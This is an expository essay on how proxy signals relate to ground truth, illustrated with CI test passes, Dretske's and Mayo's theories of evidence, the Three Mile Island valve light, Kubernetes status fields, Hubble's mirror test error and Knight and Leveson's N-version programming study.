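# Ground-truth measurement and proxy signals in engineering and machine learning

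## When a signal counts as evidence

Ground-truth measurement means determining the quantity that matters by the best means available. A proxy signal is an easier reading that people use in its place. Engineers and machine-learning researchers work mostly from proxy signals because direct examination tends to be slow or expensive, and is sometimes impossible while the system is running. A plant operator cannot look inside a closed pipe, so he reads a lamp on a panel. A researcher cannot follow a language model through a year of somebody's job, so she reads its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. Probability and philosophy both bear on how far such a reading supports a belief about the thing itself.

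Suppose a software developer changes a program and uploads the change. A continuous integration (CI) service, which automatically builds and tests software after each change, then shows a green tick. Strictly, she has learned only that a web page displays a green tick. Anything she concludes about the program is an inference that depends on how the tick was produced.

### From the program to the tick

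The artifact is the thing whose condition matters, here the program with her change. A measuring process acts on the artifact. The CI service compiles the code, starts it on a clean machine and runs a suite of tests, each of which gives the program an input and compares the output with an expected one. This process leaves a record, which is a log and an exit code (the number a program returns when it ends, by convention zero for success). Separate software reads the exit code and colours the display.

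The tick can be green whether or not the program works, because each step that produces it can fail independently. The tests may never run the changed lines. A script may discard the tests' exit code and return that of a later command that succeeded. The results page may still show the result for yesterday's version.

A signal is whatever someone reads to judge the artifact, so the tick, the log and the count of passing tests are all signals. A report is a signal that comes from something other than a direct examination of the artifact, such as the log line "all tests passed" or a colleague's message that the work is finished. A proxy is a quantity that someone measures in place of the one that matters. For example, someone might measure the share of tests that pass in place of whether the program does what its users need. Ground truth is the best available determination of the quantity that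 matters, perhaps from a careful trial on the users' own data. It can also contain errors, since somebody has to make it with some instrument.

Signals can also lose information by design. In *Sensation and Perception*, the philosopher Dretske (1981) described a speedometer that registers any speed from 0 to 99 mph and feeds a converter, which sounds one of four tones so that a novice driver knows when to change gear. If all 100 speeds are equally likely, the pointer carries about 6.6 bits of information (one bit halves the possibilities). The third tone sounds for every speed from 25 to 49 mph, so it narrows 100 possibilities to 25, which is 2 bits. A driver can't tell from the tone alone that the car was doing 43. Dretske regarded this loss as the essence of classification. It also makes a CI service useful, because developers don't want to read 4,000 test results after every edit, but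 the tick looks the same whether 4,000 tests ran or twelve.

### The likelihood ratio

How much should the tick change the developer's mind? Two probabilities settle the matter: how often a working change gets a pass, and how often a broken one does. The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second:

LR = P(pass | change works) / P(pass | change is broken)

The vertical bar reads "given that". The ratio enters through Bayes' rule, which takes its simplest form in odds (the probability that something is so, divided by the probability that it isn't):

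odds after the signal = odds before the signal × LR

Suppose that 80% of this team's changes work. Working changes pass 98% of the time, so 2% of them are false fails, red signals on working artifacts. Broken changes pass 30% of the time, and these are false passes. Out of 1,000 changes:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 784 | 16 | 800 |
| Broken | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| All | 844 | 156 | 1,000 |

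The ratio is 0.98/0.30, about 3.3. A pass raises the odds from 4:1 to about 13:1, a probability of 784/844, or 0.93. The pass is therefore evidence that the build works, though about one passing build in fourteen is still broken. A failure would have changed her estimate much more, from 0.80 to about 0.10.

Now suppose that the exit code is missing and every change passes, broken or not. The ratio is 1/1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the probability stays at 0.80. She may feel reassured by a long run of passes, but she has learned nothing from it. Any signal that is equally common in both conditions has a ratio of 1. For example, a pass has a ratio of 1 if the build passes 98% of working changes and 98% of broken ones.

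Raising the 98% to 100% lifts the ratio only from 3.27 to 3.33, although people often quote the 98% to show that a test is good. By contrast, cutting the false passes from 30% to 3% lifts the ratio to about 33 and the probability after a pass to 0.99. The starting odds matter as well. With the original suite, if only 20% of a team's changes work, a pass raises the probability that a change works from 0.20 to 0.45, so the team's green builds are broken more often than not.

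The idea that the ratio measures evidence is called the Law of Likelihood. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, traces it to the philosopher Ian Hacking, who stated in 1965 that data are better evidence for one hypothesis than for another if they are more probable under the first. The law compares hypotheses and doesn't require starting odds, which are needed only to turn evidence into a probability.

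### Dretske on gauges and their channels

Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a summary of the theory in his 1981 book, sets a much stricter standard. By his definition, a signal carries the information that a thing is in some condition if the probability of that condition, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, is exactly 1, and would be below 1 without the signal. His fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading leaves no chance that the tank is empty. The developer's tick leaves a 7% chance that the program is broken, so by this definition it does not carry the information that the change works. Dretske's standard requires a false-pass rate of zero, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite.

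Dretske gave three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. One concerns chains of signals. If a log carries the information that the tests passed, and a display carries the information that the log is clean, then the display ought to carry the information that the tests passed. He called this the xerox principle, after the photocopier. Any threshold below 1 violates it. With a threshold of 0.90, two links at 0.91 each would qualify, but the probability from end to end can fall to about 0.83. Second, a threshold below 1 would allow a signal to carry each of two facts but not their conjunction. Third, any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would break the connection between information and knowledge. For example, someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red and 6 white does not thereby know that it is red.

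An obvious objection is that no instrument ever meets this standard. For example, a voltmeter's spring can weaken, and the resistance of its leads can drift. Dretske answered that any calculation of the information a signal carries holds certain conditions fixed, which he called channel conditions. If the spring and leads are normal, the needle's position depends only on the voltage, so it carries information about the voltage. The calculation excludes the possibility of a weak spring rather than giving it a small probability. Dretske compared this to calling a refrigerator empty although it is full of air, and he admitted that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic.

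In *Probability and Information*, the philosopher of science Patrick Suppes challenged Dretske to account for the many scientific observations that come with standard errors. Scientists who try to measure an object's mass or the distance between two points get partial knowledge of it, subject to error. I think most engineers would side with Suppes, and the likelihood ratio can handle his cases because a noisy instrument has a lower ratio.

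The likelihood ratio does not show the assumptions behind it. The 98% and the 30% come from past builds, and they hold only while the CI machinery works as it did then. If someone edits the script and loses the exit code, both figures become 100%, but the tick looks the same. The ratio therefore depends on channel conditions too, and Dretske's account makes them explicit.

Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, identified a problem with Dretske's definition of information. If a signal makes something certain, it also makes certain whatever follows from it. A look at a zebra would then carry the information that the animal is not a cleverly painted mule, which a look cannot establish. Dretske himself held that no signal can rule out every imaginable way it might have arisen. Jäger concluded that perceptual information needs a considerably different theory. The more modest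 lesson for someone with a voltmeter is that the reading is no evidence that the meter works, so she has to check the meter some other way, for instance by connecting a battery of known voltage.

### Mayo on severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, judges evidence by the test's capacity to find faults. Her severity requirement is that a claim must agree with the data and that it would very probably have agreed less well if it were false. She calls a result "bad evidence, no test" when the method had little or no chance of finding a flaw. The build that always passes is the extreme case, since it has no chance of finding one. The suite in the worked example is a middling test because it fails a broken change 70% of the time.

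One of her cases is a model by Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins for predicting how a tumour would respond to chemotherapy. Between 2007 and 2010, over 100 patients signed up for clinical trials at Duke University that relied on the model. It had passed its validation, but a student later disclosed that the developers had kept only the samples that fitted best and removed more than half of the originals. When Baggerly and Coombes, two researchers at another cancer centre, kept the training and test data apart, the predictions were no better than chance. A useless model would also have passed the original validation.

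In the cases so far, severity and the likelihood ratio agree because both depend on how often a false claim passes. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) describes two cases where they disagree.

The first is selection. The statistician Richard Royall, who defended the Law of Likelihood, gave an example. Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck and turns over the ace of diamonds. This result has probability 1 if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds and 1/52 if the deck is normal, so the likelihood ratio favours the trick deck by a factor of 52. But any other card would have favoured a matching trick deck just as strongly. A normal deck therefore always produces "strong evidence" of trickery, and the test has zero severity.

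Royall accepted this. He held that the card is evidence for the trick deck, but that a sensible person still disbelieves the trick-deck hypothesis because she started out thinking trick decks very unlikely. A Bayesian can add a stronger defence. If the initial probability of trickery is spread evenly over the 52 possible trick decks, seeing the ace does not change the probability that the deck is a trick deck of some kind. Mayo replies that appealing to low initial belief misidentifies the problem. She argues that the same hypothesis deserves more credit if someone named it before looking at the data than if someone found it by searching the data afterwards, and that a probability attached to the hypothesis cannot express this difference.

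Suppose a team releases a change that does nothing, checks twenty independent metrics, and reports any that rise past a threshold that chance alone crosses 5% of the time. At least one metric will cross the threshold in 64% of such releases. The likelihood ratio between "the change raised this metric" and "the change did nothing" is the same whether or not the team chose the metric in advance, so the ratio for that metric alone doesn't account for the team having checked nineteen others.

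Some apparent disputes of this kind are only about missing records. A developer with an unreliable test suite may rerun it until the build turns green. If a broken change passes each run with probability 0.30, independently, then five attempts yield a green build 83% of the time, and the true likelihood ratio for "green within five attempts" is about 1.2. The likelihood account handles this case correctly as long as the failed runs stay in the record, since four reds and a green, at the rates above, count heavily against the change. The developer makes a mistake if the display keeps only the last run and they apply the single-run ratio of 3.3 to it.

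The second difference is which alternatives a claim is tested against. Mayo discusses an example in which a single white swan counts as overwhelming evidence that 90% of swans are white, because the only alternative considered is that all swans are black. The swan does not rule out 30% or 60%. Similarly, if the only alternative to "the change works" is "the change does not compile", a pass from a build that only compiles the code gives an infinite likelihood ratio, even though most broken programs compile. For a pass to support the claim that the change works, the denominator has to cover every way the change could be broken, weighted by how often each occurs. Severity requires this from the start. In *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), Mayo insists that her account considers alternatives without being comparative.

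Severity has its own limitation, which is that it does not give the probability that a change works. Suppose a test suite catches 97% of broken changes and passes 98% of working ones, but only 5% of a team's changes work. More than a third of the changes that pass will be broken, although each has passed a demanding test. Mayo would not count this as a refutation, since she treats "well tested" and "probable" as separate goals, but a developer deciding whether to release a change needs both.

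### Whether the signal depends on the artifact, and what it measures

A green signal on a broken artifact can come about in two quite different ways, and the remedies differ as well.

The signal may not depend on the artifact at all. Dretske describes a thermometer that reads 72°F in his room while another room happens to be at 72°F too. The reading is true of both rooms, but it carries information only about his, because it would have been different if his room had been colder. One can test whether a signal depends on an artifact by changing the artifact and watching the signal. The developer can break her program on purpose and see whether the tick turns red. Mayo runs a similar test on her bathroom scales. Three scales show that she gained about four pounds on a trip abroad, and she rules out a fault in them by adding three copies of a one-pound book and seeing that every scale registers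 the added weight correctly.

A signal can also depend faithfully on the artifact but measure the wrong quantity. Mayo's scales respond to weight, but even a better scale could not tell someone whether she had put on fat or muscle. Mayo's more serious example is hormone replacement therapy. Many studies correctly found that women who took it had less heart disease, but these women were also healthier, better educated and less obese than the women who did not. The studies measured the association between the therapy and heart disease, while doctors wanted to know the therapy's effect. When researchers later ran a large randomised trial, they found an increased risk of heart disease. Repeating the earlier studies could not have exposed the mistake, because each repetition would have measured the same association.

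A signal that is independent of the artifact has a likelihood ratio of 1 for every claim about it. A signal that measures the wrong quantity can have a ratio of 100 for one claim and close to 1 for another. For example, a test suite may check the sums on an invoice very well but be useless as evidence that the invoice reaches the right customer. Breaking the sums on purpose will make the build fail, so the suite passes the first check. Detecting the second fault requires a comparison with ground truth, in this case with where the invoices went. This comparison may need to be repeated, because a proxy can stop tracking its target once people start to aim at the proxy (Goodhart's law).

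### Weak evidence

A signal with a ratio close to, but not exactly, 1 is still weak evidence. The green build from five attempts raises the developer's confidence from 0.80 to 0.83. Weak signals can add up to strong evidence if their errors are independent. Three such checks with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 8, which raises her confidence from 0.80 to 0.97. Mayo calls this lift-off, where a conclusion is more reliable than any of its premises. Three runs of the same test suite don't have independent errors, because a suite that misses a fault once will usually miss it again.

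One result of a check can also be weak evidence while the other is decisive. Suppose all working changes compile, but so do 95% of broken ones. A successful compilation has a likelihood ratio of 1.05, so it raises the probability that a change works only from 0.80 to 0.81. A failed compilation lowers it to zero. Over 1,000 changes, the compiler stops ten of the 200 broken ones, in a few seconds each, and rejects no working ones.

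## The valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the operators of a nuclear reactor near Middletown, Pennsylvania, concluded from a light on a control panel that a valve had closed. The light was working as wired, but the wiring did not connect it to the valve's position. The valve was open, and the reactor's cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, called this the worst accident in the history of commercial nuclear power.

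### The valve and its light

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, TMI-2, was a pressurised-water reactor, in which water flows through the hot core at such high pressure that it normally stays liquid. A tank called the pressuriser, partly filled with water and with steam above it, controlled the pressure. The pilot-operated relief valve at the top of this tank was designed to open when the pressure rose too high and let steam out through a drain pipe. The same line had a second valve, the block valve, which operators could shut from the control room if the relief valve leaked or stuck.

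To close the relief valve, a control circuit cuts the current to an electromagnet once the pressure has dropped far enough. A small pilot valve should then close, after which steam pressure should push the main valve shut. The light was on while the electromagnet had current and went out when the current stopped, even if the pilot valve jammed or the main valve failed to close fully.

The light therefore gave no evidence about whether the valve had closed when commanded (its likelihood ratio was 1). It was a reasonable way to check the circuit, since it would have stayed on if the circuit had wrongly held the valve open, but the operators used it to check the valve.

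The relief valve had stuck open at TMI-2 a year earlier, and the light was added to the control room after that incident. The plant's owners therefore had good reason to want the panel to show the valve's position, but the light showed only the command sent to the valve. A technician could have found the problem by holding the valve open with the current off and looking at the light. But the utility did not class the relief valve as "safety-related", so its quality assurance programme never covered it.

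### The morning of the accident

The accident began at 4:00 a.m. in the part of the plant that returns water from the turbine. The trigger was probably the water-purifying equipment there, which had broken down repeatedly over the previous 18 months. The reactor's own water could no longer shed heat at the normal rate, so its pressure rose and the relief valve opened, as it should. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown and still needs water around it.

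The pressure then fell and the control circuit cut the current. The light went out, but the valve stayed open. TMI-2 now had a small-break loss-of-coolant accident, meaning water was leaving the cooling system through a fairly small hole.

The emergency system for this situation, high pressure injection, came on automatically and pumped in 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rising. According to the President's Commission, they had been conditioned to hold that level at a specified value, and they worried that the plant was "going solid", or filling completely with water. Without a cushion of steam, small changes in the amount of water can cause large swings in pressure. The operators therefore cut the injection to less than 100 gallons a minute.

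Because the leak was at the top of the pressurizer, the water level there rose even as the system lost water. Escaping steam lowered the pressure until water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the new steam pushed water into the pressurizer. The pressurizer's gauge could be accurate and still mislead anyone who used it to judge the core, and TMI-2 had no gauge for the water level over the core itself. The operators knew in general terms that the reactor's water could reach its boiling point, but they had no specific training in why this was dangerous.

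Two proxies therefore failed at the same time, for different reasons. The light did not respond to the valve's position, and the level gauge measured water in the pressurizer rather than in the reactor core. Each reading made the other easier to believe, because a crew who thought the valve was shut had no obvious reason to think the reactor was short of water.

With so little water coming in, much of the core was uncovered for long periods. The Commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on about 90% of the fuel rods, and that the hot cladding had reacted with steam to produce at least 1,000 pounds of hydrogen. Some of this gas burned or exploded inside the containment building and raised the pressure by 28 pounds per square inch. Almost all of the radioactive iodine that left the fuel stayed inside the plant. Seven months later, these figures for the core were still estimates,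 and the Commission did not expect to be certain about the damage until someone recovered and examined the core material.

### The other instruments

The control room had plenty of evidence that the light was misleading, most importantly the falling pressure. If the valve had closed and the emergency pumps were filling the system, the pressure should have recovered. Falling pressure with a rising pressurizer level pointed to a leak at the top of the pressurizer. The crew gave priority to the level because their training had taught them to.

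Another crew had already made this mistake in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The pressure fell, the water level rose, and the operators interfered with the injection of cooling water. They shut the block valve after about 20 minutes, and the incident did no serious harm because the reactor was at only 9% power. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memorandum that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core, and he urged the company to send operators clear instructions. The company still had not done so when the accident happened at Three Mile Island thirteen months after his warning.

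The temperature of the drain pipe was also evidence of an open relief valve, since steam passing through the valve heats the pipe beyond it. However, the pipe at TMI-2 had been hot for weeks. A plant procedure required operators to shut the block valve if the temperature went above 130°F. It had been well above that, and the block valve was still open on the morning of the accident. A high reading therefore no longer distinguished that morning from an ordinary one. The actual temperature might still have done so, since an open valve should heat the pipe more than a slow leak does, or keep it hot for longer after the valve should have closed. But nobody had given the operators adequate figures for what to expect after the valve had opened.

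Other instruments were hard to see. The drain pipe led to a tank, and a tank that keeps filling is fairly direct evidence that something upstream is open. The tank's gauges were on the back of the control panel, where operators working at the front could not see them. *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980) counted 1,900 displays on the room's vertical panels. An operator at the 5th percentile, standing at the front panels, could not see 503 of them. A maintenance tag also covered an indicator light for one of the valves in the emergency feedwater line, a backup water supply that helps carry heat away from the reactor. Those valves were closed that morning when they should have been open.

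The alarms were little help. More than 100 went off in the early stages, and the operators had no way to silence the minor ones. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, so the crew were used to them. A printer recorded the alarms as they came in and could have shown the operators the order of events, but it was running more than an hour late and jammed at one point. Several other instruments went off scale.

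The operators also knew too little about how often relief valves stick. Before 1979, relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, but the company neither told its customers nor stressed the problem in its training. An operator who knew about those cases would have been much quicker to recognize the hot pipe and falling pressure as signs of a stuck valve.

No single reading was conclusive, and a tired crew at four in the morning could accept an innocent explanation for each. Together they were strong evidence that the valve was open, because a leaking valve, a filling tank and falling pressure rarely coincide otherwise. The operators should not have treated the light as evidence against them. They could also have tested whether the valve was open by shutting the block valve and watching the pressure. The leak stopped when the block valve was finally shut.

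### Whether the light caused the accident

The case for blaming the light is straightforward. The Commission found that the operators relied on it, believed the valve had closed, and did not heed the other indications. If the panel had shown that the valve was open, the operators would very probably have shut the block valve within minutes, and the plant would have lost little water.

The same findings strongly suggest that the light was not the whole cause. The Commission concluded that the operators would have prevented the core damage, even with the relief valve stuck open, if they had left the injection alone. The emergency pumps could make up for the leak. The damage depended on two mistaken beliefs, one about the valve and one about the water, and correcting either would probably have prevented it.

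The crew at Davis-Besse, who had a different control room, also interfered with the injection, apparently because of the rising level. This suggests that the mistake about the water came from how the industry trained its operators and would have been likely at TMI-2 even with a different valve light. The comparison is imperfect, because the Davis-Besse reactor was at 9% power, which gave its crew far more time to recover. Still, the light seems to better explain why the leak lasted more than two hours than why the operators turned down the water.

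The crew's instructions were also poor. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve omitted the fact that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone shut the block valve. Malone and colleagues described the plant's procedures as "grossly deficient" in helping operators to diagnose the valve failure or decide when to override the injection. Operators spent only 5% of their training time on a simulator, although Malone and colleagues considered diagnosis the essential skill and simulation the best way to teach it. The training programme nevertheless complied fully with the government's standards. Compliance was itself a poor proxy for what mattered, which was whether an operator could work out what was wrong with a reactor. The Commission similarly complained that people throughout the industry had come to equate meeting the regulations with being safe.

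Other investigators had named operator error as the fundamental cause. The Commission agreed that the accident would have stayed minor if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, but it did not think this explained why they had turned it down. It cited their training, confusing procedures, and the failure to pass on lessons from earlier incidents. Malone and colleagues went further and concluded that the errors were not due to deficiencies in the operators.

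That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. They built a full-scale mock-up of the control panels from 280 photographs, and the crew who had been on duty walked through their actions in the first 150 minutes. The team also scored the panels against design standards, and three of the most relevant sections failed 91% of the applicable criteria for displays. This shows that the room was badly designed, but not which defect led to which mistake. Because the team had no better-trained crew to compare, they also couldn't show how one would have done in the same room.

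A direct position sensor on the valve would still have been worth having, because it would have removed one of the two mistaken beliefs and required just a switch and some cable. It would not have helped with a leak elsewhere in the system, where the pressurizer level could also have misled a crew who trusted it.

### Desired and observed state in software

Software teams also have to distinguish the command from the actual state when they release a new version of a program. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, most objects have a `spec`, which describes the requested state, and a `status`, which describes the state the system most recently observed. Background programs called controllers keep trying to make the observed state match the requested one.

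Suppose a developer runs three copies of a web service and wants to move them from version 1 to version 2. She edits the Deployment, the object that specifies the version and the number of copies, and submits it. The command line then prints that the Deployment is "configured". This means that Kubernetes has accepted and stored the new `spec`, but version 2 may not be running anywhere yet.

If she mistypes the version number and asks for a version that doesn't exist, she gets the same reply. With the default settings, Kubernetes tries to start one new copy and keeps the three old ones until the new copy is ready. The new copy never starts, so the old ones keep the website working. When she lists her Deployments, the READY column shows 3/3 because it counts ready copies of either version. The UP-TO-DATE column counts only the copies created from the new `spec`, and it stays at 1.

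She can find the problem with `kubectl rollout status`, which waits for the new copies to become available and returns an error if the release makes no progress before a deadline, ten minutes by default. The `status` also includes the number of the last `spec` the controller processed, so she can tell whether it refers to her latest change or an earlier one.

The observed status can mislead her too. Kubernetes decides whether a copy is ready by running a test that the team supplies, such as requesting a page. Without one, a copy counts as ready once it is running, even if it answers every request with an error. To find out whether her users are getting version 2, she has to send the service a real request and check both the answer and the version that produced it.

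## The test instrument for Hubble's mirror

Unlike the valve light at Three Mile Island, the instrument that the makers of the Hubble Space Telescope used to test its main mirror did respond to the thing it was meant to measure. It was very precise, but it compared the mirror with the wrong shape. The space shuttle Discovery carried Hubble into orbit on 24 April 1990, and within two months its operators knew that it could not focus properly. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), produced by a board chaired by Lew Allen, the director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, traced the fault to a lens 1.3 mm out of place in the test instrument.

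### How a null corrector works

Hubble's primary mirror is a concave disc of glass 2.4 metres across. The Perkin-Elmer Corporation polished it in Danbury, Connecticut, to a tolerance of a small fraction of a wavelength of light. Opticians measure such surfaces with an interferometer, which splits a beam of light in two, reflects one part off the mirror and the other off a reference surface, and brings them back together. The recombined light forms stripes called fringes, which are bright where the two waves arrive in step and dark where they are half a wavelength out.

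A mirror shaped like part of a sphere is easy to test. The optician places a point of light at the centre of the sphere, so every ray meets the glass at a right angle and returns along its own path. A perfect mirror produces straight, evenly spaced interference fringes, which bend wherever the glass is too high or too low. Perkin-Elmer used a red laser with a wavelength of 632.8 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). A shift of one fringe meant that the surface was off by half a wavelength, or about 316 nm, because an error in the surface changes the length of the light's path both to the mirror and back.

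But spherical mirrors make poor images because light from the edge of the mirror focuses at a different point from light near the middle, a defect called spherical aberration. Hubble's mirror therefore had to be a hyperboloid, which is slightly flatter than a sphere towards the edge. Rays from a single point do not all meet a hyperboloid at right angles, so the fringes would bend even if the mirror were perfect.

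As Su explains in *How Hubble Space Telescope failed*, a null corrector solves this problem with a set of lenses or mirrors that reshapes the light on its way to the mirror under test, so that every ray meets a perfect hyperboloid at a right angle. A mirror with that shape then gives straight fringes, as a spherical mirror does without the corrector.

The null corrector acts as a template made of light. Opticians test the mirror against it, polish away glass where the surface is too high, and repeat this many times until the fringes are straight. Straight fringes show that the mirror matches the template, but the mirror has the right shape only if the template is correct.

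### The misplaced lens

Earlier telescope makers had used null correctors made only of lenses. Perkin-Elmer decided these would not be precise enough and designed a reflective null corrector with two small spherical mirrors and one lens. The designers could calculate the template from the dimensions of the three parts and the distances between them. Those distances had to be correct to within 10 micrometres.

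Technicians set the distances with metal rods of known length. They located the end of a rod without touching it by focusing a beam of light on its polished tip and watching the interference pattern in the reflected light. A cap with a small hole fitted over the tip to keep the beam centred. The top of the cap had a non-reflecting coating, but some of the coating had broken away beside the hole. The beam apparently bounced off this bare patch instead of the tip of the rod, which put the measurement out by 1.3 mm, or 130 times the permitted error.

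A warning sign appeared while the technicians were positioning the lens. The adjusting screws ran out of travel, and someone added spacers to move the lens further. The Board thought this should have led to a formal review. A NASA representative remembered approving one, but nobody could find the paperwork.

The story of the rod is a reconstruction, because the records from the time are missing. The Board repeated the procedure with the original equipment and found the mistake easy to make, "even probable". The position of the lens is much more certain. The null corrector had sat unused in its test tower since the work on Hubble ended, so the Board could measure the spacing, first with light and then with a rod. The two results agreed to about 0.1 mm.

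Because its lens was in the wrong place, the null corrector produced a template for a slightly flatter mirror, and Perkin-Elmer polished the glass to fit. In the final test, in February 1982, the mirror matched the template to better than 0.014 wave rms (root mean square, an average that gives extra weight to large errors), which was better than the contract required. The true error was about 0.4 wave rms at a wavelength of 632.8 nm, ten times the tolerance. This equals about 250 nm in the reflected light and half as much in the glass. Hubble was supposed to concentrate 70% of a star's light within a radius of 0.1 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but that share of the light was spread over a radius of 0.7 arcseconds.

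The polishing also removed a sign that the null corrector was faulty. A correct mirror would have produced bent fringes under it, and people would have had to ask why. But the opticians kept polishing until the fringes were straight, as they would have done wherever the corrector's lens was. The final test was good evidence that the mirror was smooth, since a bump would have bent the fringes. It was no evidence that the null corrector was correct, because straight fringes were equally likely either way (a likelihood ratio of 1).

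### The two instruments that showed the error

Perkin-Elmer's staff had built an inverse null corrector, a small optical unit that fitted below the reflective null corrector and returned light as a perfect primary mirror would. They used it to align the equipment at the beginning and end of each series of tests. It should have produced straight fringes, but in February 1981, two months before the polishing was finished, the fringes were clearly curved, and no adjustment straightened them. The technicians blamed the spacing of the lenses in the inverse null corrector.

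The other instrument was a refractive null corrector, an older type made only of lenses. Perkin-Elmer had used it for the early shaping of the mirror and brought it back in May 1981 to measure the curvature near the mirror's centre. Its fringes were also curved, but nobody analysed them at the time. The procedure needed only the fringes near the middle, and the staff considered this instrument less precise than the reflective one. When several people analysed the fringes in 1990, they found spherical aberration of 0.4 wave rms, about the same as the error in orbit.

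They had some reason to doubt the inverse null corrector, which was sensitive to alignment and contained a small design error. Perkin-Elmer believed that only the reflective null corrector could provide the accuracy the mirror's specification required. When two instruments disagree slightly, it is usually sensible to believe the more precise one.

The disagreement was large compared with the error of either instrument. According to the Board's analysis, the refractive null corrector was accurate to 0.02 wave, a twentieth of the 0.4-wave error it showed. The inverse null corrector was accurate to 0.14 wave, which was far too crude to certify Hubble's mirror but about three times better than needed to reveal an error of 0.4 wave. Perkin-Elmer's staff did not have these figures, which date from 1990, but they could have worked them out, and the decision to discount both instruments depended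 on how accurate they were.

The two warnings also supported each other. The inverse null corrector tested the reflective null corrector without the mirror, and the refractive null corrector tested the mirror independently of the reflective one. A single fault in the reflective null corrector explained both results, whereas continuing to trust it required Perkin-Elmer to assume a separate large fault in each of the other two instruments. Rodney's *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned* reports that independent optical consultants thought a deliberate cross-check would have shown discrepancies "too large to ignore".

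The company's vocabulary probably made the evidence easier to dismiss. Its engineers called the reflective null corrector "certified" and the other two "uncertified", but they never defined the terms, and the Board found no document certifying anything. Nobody remeasured the lens spacing after the first assembly. The design was meant to allow remeasurement, but the rod for the larger mirror was too long to fit into the assembled instrument. The curved fringes deeply worried some members of the optical division, but their concerns apparently never left the division. In the Los Angeles Times' *3 Tests That Found Hubble Flaw Ignored, Probe Finds*, Allen also held NASA responsible for failing to supervise the work.

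NASA had also required Perkin-Elmer to hire Eastman Kodak to make a backup mirror. Kodak checked its mirror with two null correctors, one refractive and one reflective, both of a different design from Perkin-Elmer's, and the mirror passed both tests. Testing either company's mirror with the other's equipment would have exposed the error, but nobody did this.

A full test of the assembled telescope would have cost about as much as the optical assembly itself. The project's managers believed that a test had to be as accurate as the mirrors to be useful, so they did without one. They had not recognized that finding a large error takes less accuracy than confirming that a mirror is right, and that a much cheaper test could have detected the error in Hubble's mirror.

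### Shared and separate faults

The many tests that Perkin-Elmer ran during the polishing agreed with one another, but they all used the same misplaced lens, so they shared the same errors. Repeated runs of one test suite share errors in the same way.

Agreement between checks is stronger evidence when the checks rarely fail together. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 mirrors, of which 2,000 have the wrong shape. Good mirrors always pass inspection. Each testing instrument catches 90% of the bad ones, so a single instrument lets 200 bad mirrors through.

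If the instruments have unrelated faults, a second one catches 90% of those 200, and only 20 get past both. Suppose instead that the factory built all its instruments from one drawing with a mistake in it, and the mistake makes every instrument pass the same 160 bad mirrors. Each instrument also misses about 2.2% of the other 1,840, or about 40, because of separate faults, so each one alone still misses 200.

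| Instruments that pass the mirror | Bad mirrors passed, separate faults | Bad mirrors passed, shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 200 |
| Two | 20 | 161 |
| Five | 0.02 | 160 |

With separate faults, the likelihood ratio rises from 10 for one pass to 100 for two and 100,000 for five. With the shared fault, it rises from 10 to 12.4 and cannot exceed 12.5, however many instruments the factory uses.

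Each instrument misses 10% of bad mirrors in both situations, so the factory cannot tell from the instruments' separate records which situation it is in. It has to run the instruments on the same bad mirrors and count how often they miss the same ones.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

John Knight and Nancy Leveson did this kind of count on software. Engineers had proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given versions will fail together on one input in a million. The idea was already in use, for example in the Airbus A310, which had two separately written programs in the control system for its slats and flaps. Some engineers also proposed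 testing software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming the output was right whenever they agreed.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read a set of radar points, check 15 mostly geometrical conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared.

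The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th, heavily tested reference program. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 output values differed from the reference program's. If the reference program shared a mistake with all the others, the comparison would have missed those common failures, so such a mistake could not have produced the result they found.

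The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The expected number under independence was about 127, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). To test the difference, Knight and Leveson calculated

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

where K is the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed, n is the number of inputs, and P is the probability of such a joint failure if the programs fail independently. They set 2.33 as the threshold for rejecting independence, and z came out at 100.51. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

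The students made similar mistakes on the same difficult points, although they had not copied from each other, and the joint failures involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the rounding that the task required. Others forgot one of the two angles, 0° and 180°, at which three points lie on a straight line. This kind of oversight made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Separate authorship is therefore only a proxy for what people want from multiple checks, which is that they fail on different inputs.

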